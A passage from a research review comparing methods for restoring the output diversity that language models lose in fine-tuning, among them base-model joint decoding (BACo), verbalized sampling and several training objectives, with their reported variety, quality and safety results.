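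Wang and colleagues plotted variety against quality at many settings for each method and measured the area under the curve. BACo scored 0.403 and the next best method 0.261. The gain disappeared when they paired two assistants instead of an assistant and a base model, which suggests that the variety comes from the base model. But the assistant alone, run at different temperatures, provided more of the best trade-offs than BACo did (39% against 33%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to long, poor answers at high temperatures, which inflate measures of varied wording. When variety was measured by meaning, BACo provided more of the best trade-offs (41% against 29%).

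Four expert annotators preferred BACo for variety on 79% of NoveltyBench prompts and 64% of prompts from real conversations. They also rated its quality higher, at 4.04 against 2.83 out of 5 on NoveltyBench, but a reward model scored the two almost equally, so the size of the quality gain is uncertain. On school mathematics, BACo gave more varied solutions than the assistant at similar accuracy.

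With a high threshold, answers sometimes ended too early. Safety may be a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues didn't test safety in their main experiments, and they recommend using BACo with content filters. They found that the base model contributed most at the start of an answer, where a refusal normally begins. BACo could therefore replace the opening of a refusal with the start of a harmful answer, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

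### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of the same name that responds to typicality bias using only a prompt. VentureBeat gives the wording as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." A program can then pick one answer at random according to the stated probabilities, or the user can read them all. The idea is that a model that favors the most typical reply will give one particular joke when asked for a joke, but a varied list when asked for a distribution of jokes.

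Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling gives 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as direct prompting, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Later tests are more mixed. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares the methods on four commercial models, with 64 answers per prompt. With verbalized sampling, an automatic judge's quality score fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. It also tests a method in which a separately trained model writes eight creative cues for each request. On all four models, the cues gave less variety than verbalized sampling but better quality than direct prompting, and combining the two methods gave the best overall scores.

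The stated probabilities may contribute little. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reviews evidence that models can often describe a probability distribution accurately but sample from it badly, which is a reason to use a program for the sampling. But a model can describe a die accurately more easily than it can estimate how often it would tell each of five jokes. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) discards the probabilities when it uses the method as a baseline. It also had to ask for stories of about 400 words, because the model otherwise wrote single sentences.

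A plain request for all possible answers may work as well as one that also asks for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o reached a coverage score of 92.8% on simple questions with the plain request, when allowed up to 100 answers, and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities. Most of the benefit could therefore come from generating each answer with the earlier ones in context.

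### How the methods compare

| Method | What changes | Coverage restored | What is given up | Consistency and safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation-anchored training | Pretraining data and SFT loss | Range of subjects across answers | Labelling cost, perhaps a little ability | Ability and judged quality, but no safety test |
| Soft Preference Learning | Preference objective | Minority preferences, varied solutions | Reliability on single attempts | Quality and accuracy, but no test of refusals |
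| MoDA | Reward and system prompt | Different ideas when roles are on | Extra training | Seven ability tests, no test of refusals |
| DMPO | Loss with verifiable rewards | Alternative solutions the model already samples | Extra term to tune | Checked solutions, no safety result reported |
| Higher temperature | Token probabilities | Mostly varied wording | Coherence | Quality and accuracy, but not safety |
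| Joint decoding (BACo) | Source of each token | Ideas the base model still has | Two models to run, some early endings | Quality and accuracy, no safety test in the main experiments |
| Verbalized sampling | Prompt | Answers the assistant can still list | Sometimes quality or length | Accuracy and safety, with no loss reported |

Most of these studies measure consistency as average quality or accuracy, which can miss rare but serious failures. If a change raises the rate of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the average quality score will hardly drop.

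### Whether inference can repair losses made in training

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from tests on Olmo 3 that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". This seems to conflict with the results for joint decoding and verbalized sampling, but the only inference-time change they tested was switching off the written reasoning. They cite Verine and colleagues for the finding that adjusting the temperature can't restore the lost diversity. *PRISM* (2026) takes the more moderate view that training data and learned weights, as well as decoding choices, can affect how much diversity is lost, so it proposes a training method.

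BACo is compatible with their conclusion because it uses the base model's weights, which never lost the variety, alongside the fine-tuned ones. Verbalized sampling is harder to reconcile with it, because it gets more varied answers from the fine-tuned weights alone. Those answers must still have had a reasonable probability under some prompt, even if they had almost none under the usual one. Similarly, text-davinci-002 simulated much fairer die rolls when janus had it imitate a Python interpreter.

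Prompting can therefore recover answers that fine-tuning has made less common by default, but probably not those it has made unlikely under every prompt. The best evidence on how many it can recover is from Springer and colleagues, who asked released assistants for up to 32 stories at once and told them to make the stories different. Variety rose but stayed below the base models' level. Some of the remaining gap may consist of poor stories that aren't worth recovering.

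A better test would collect good answers from the base model and count how many the assistant ever gives under verbalized sampling. None of these studies did this, so the share of useful variety that prompting can recover is still unknown.

### Results at the scale of frontier models

Prompting is the only one of these methods tested on large commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, because outside researchers can't access their weights. The results are mixed. In *Creative Priming*, verbalized sampling produced more variety than the creative cues on all four models, but it lowered judged quality on the two OpenAI models.

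Wang and colleagues tried joint decoding on a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. Most answers were still alike, but 15% fell in the range the researchers counted as truly different, compared with 8% for min-p sampling at equal quality.

Tests of the training methods used much smaller models, with up to 2.5 billion parameters for annotation-anchored training, 7 billion for SPL and 8 billion for MoDA. If larger models do lose more variety in fine-tuning, these tests may understate how much variety a frontier developer would have to recover. SPL would take among the least compute to try at that scale, because it changes only the preference loss and needs no new pretraining.
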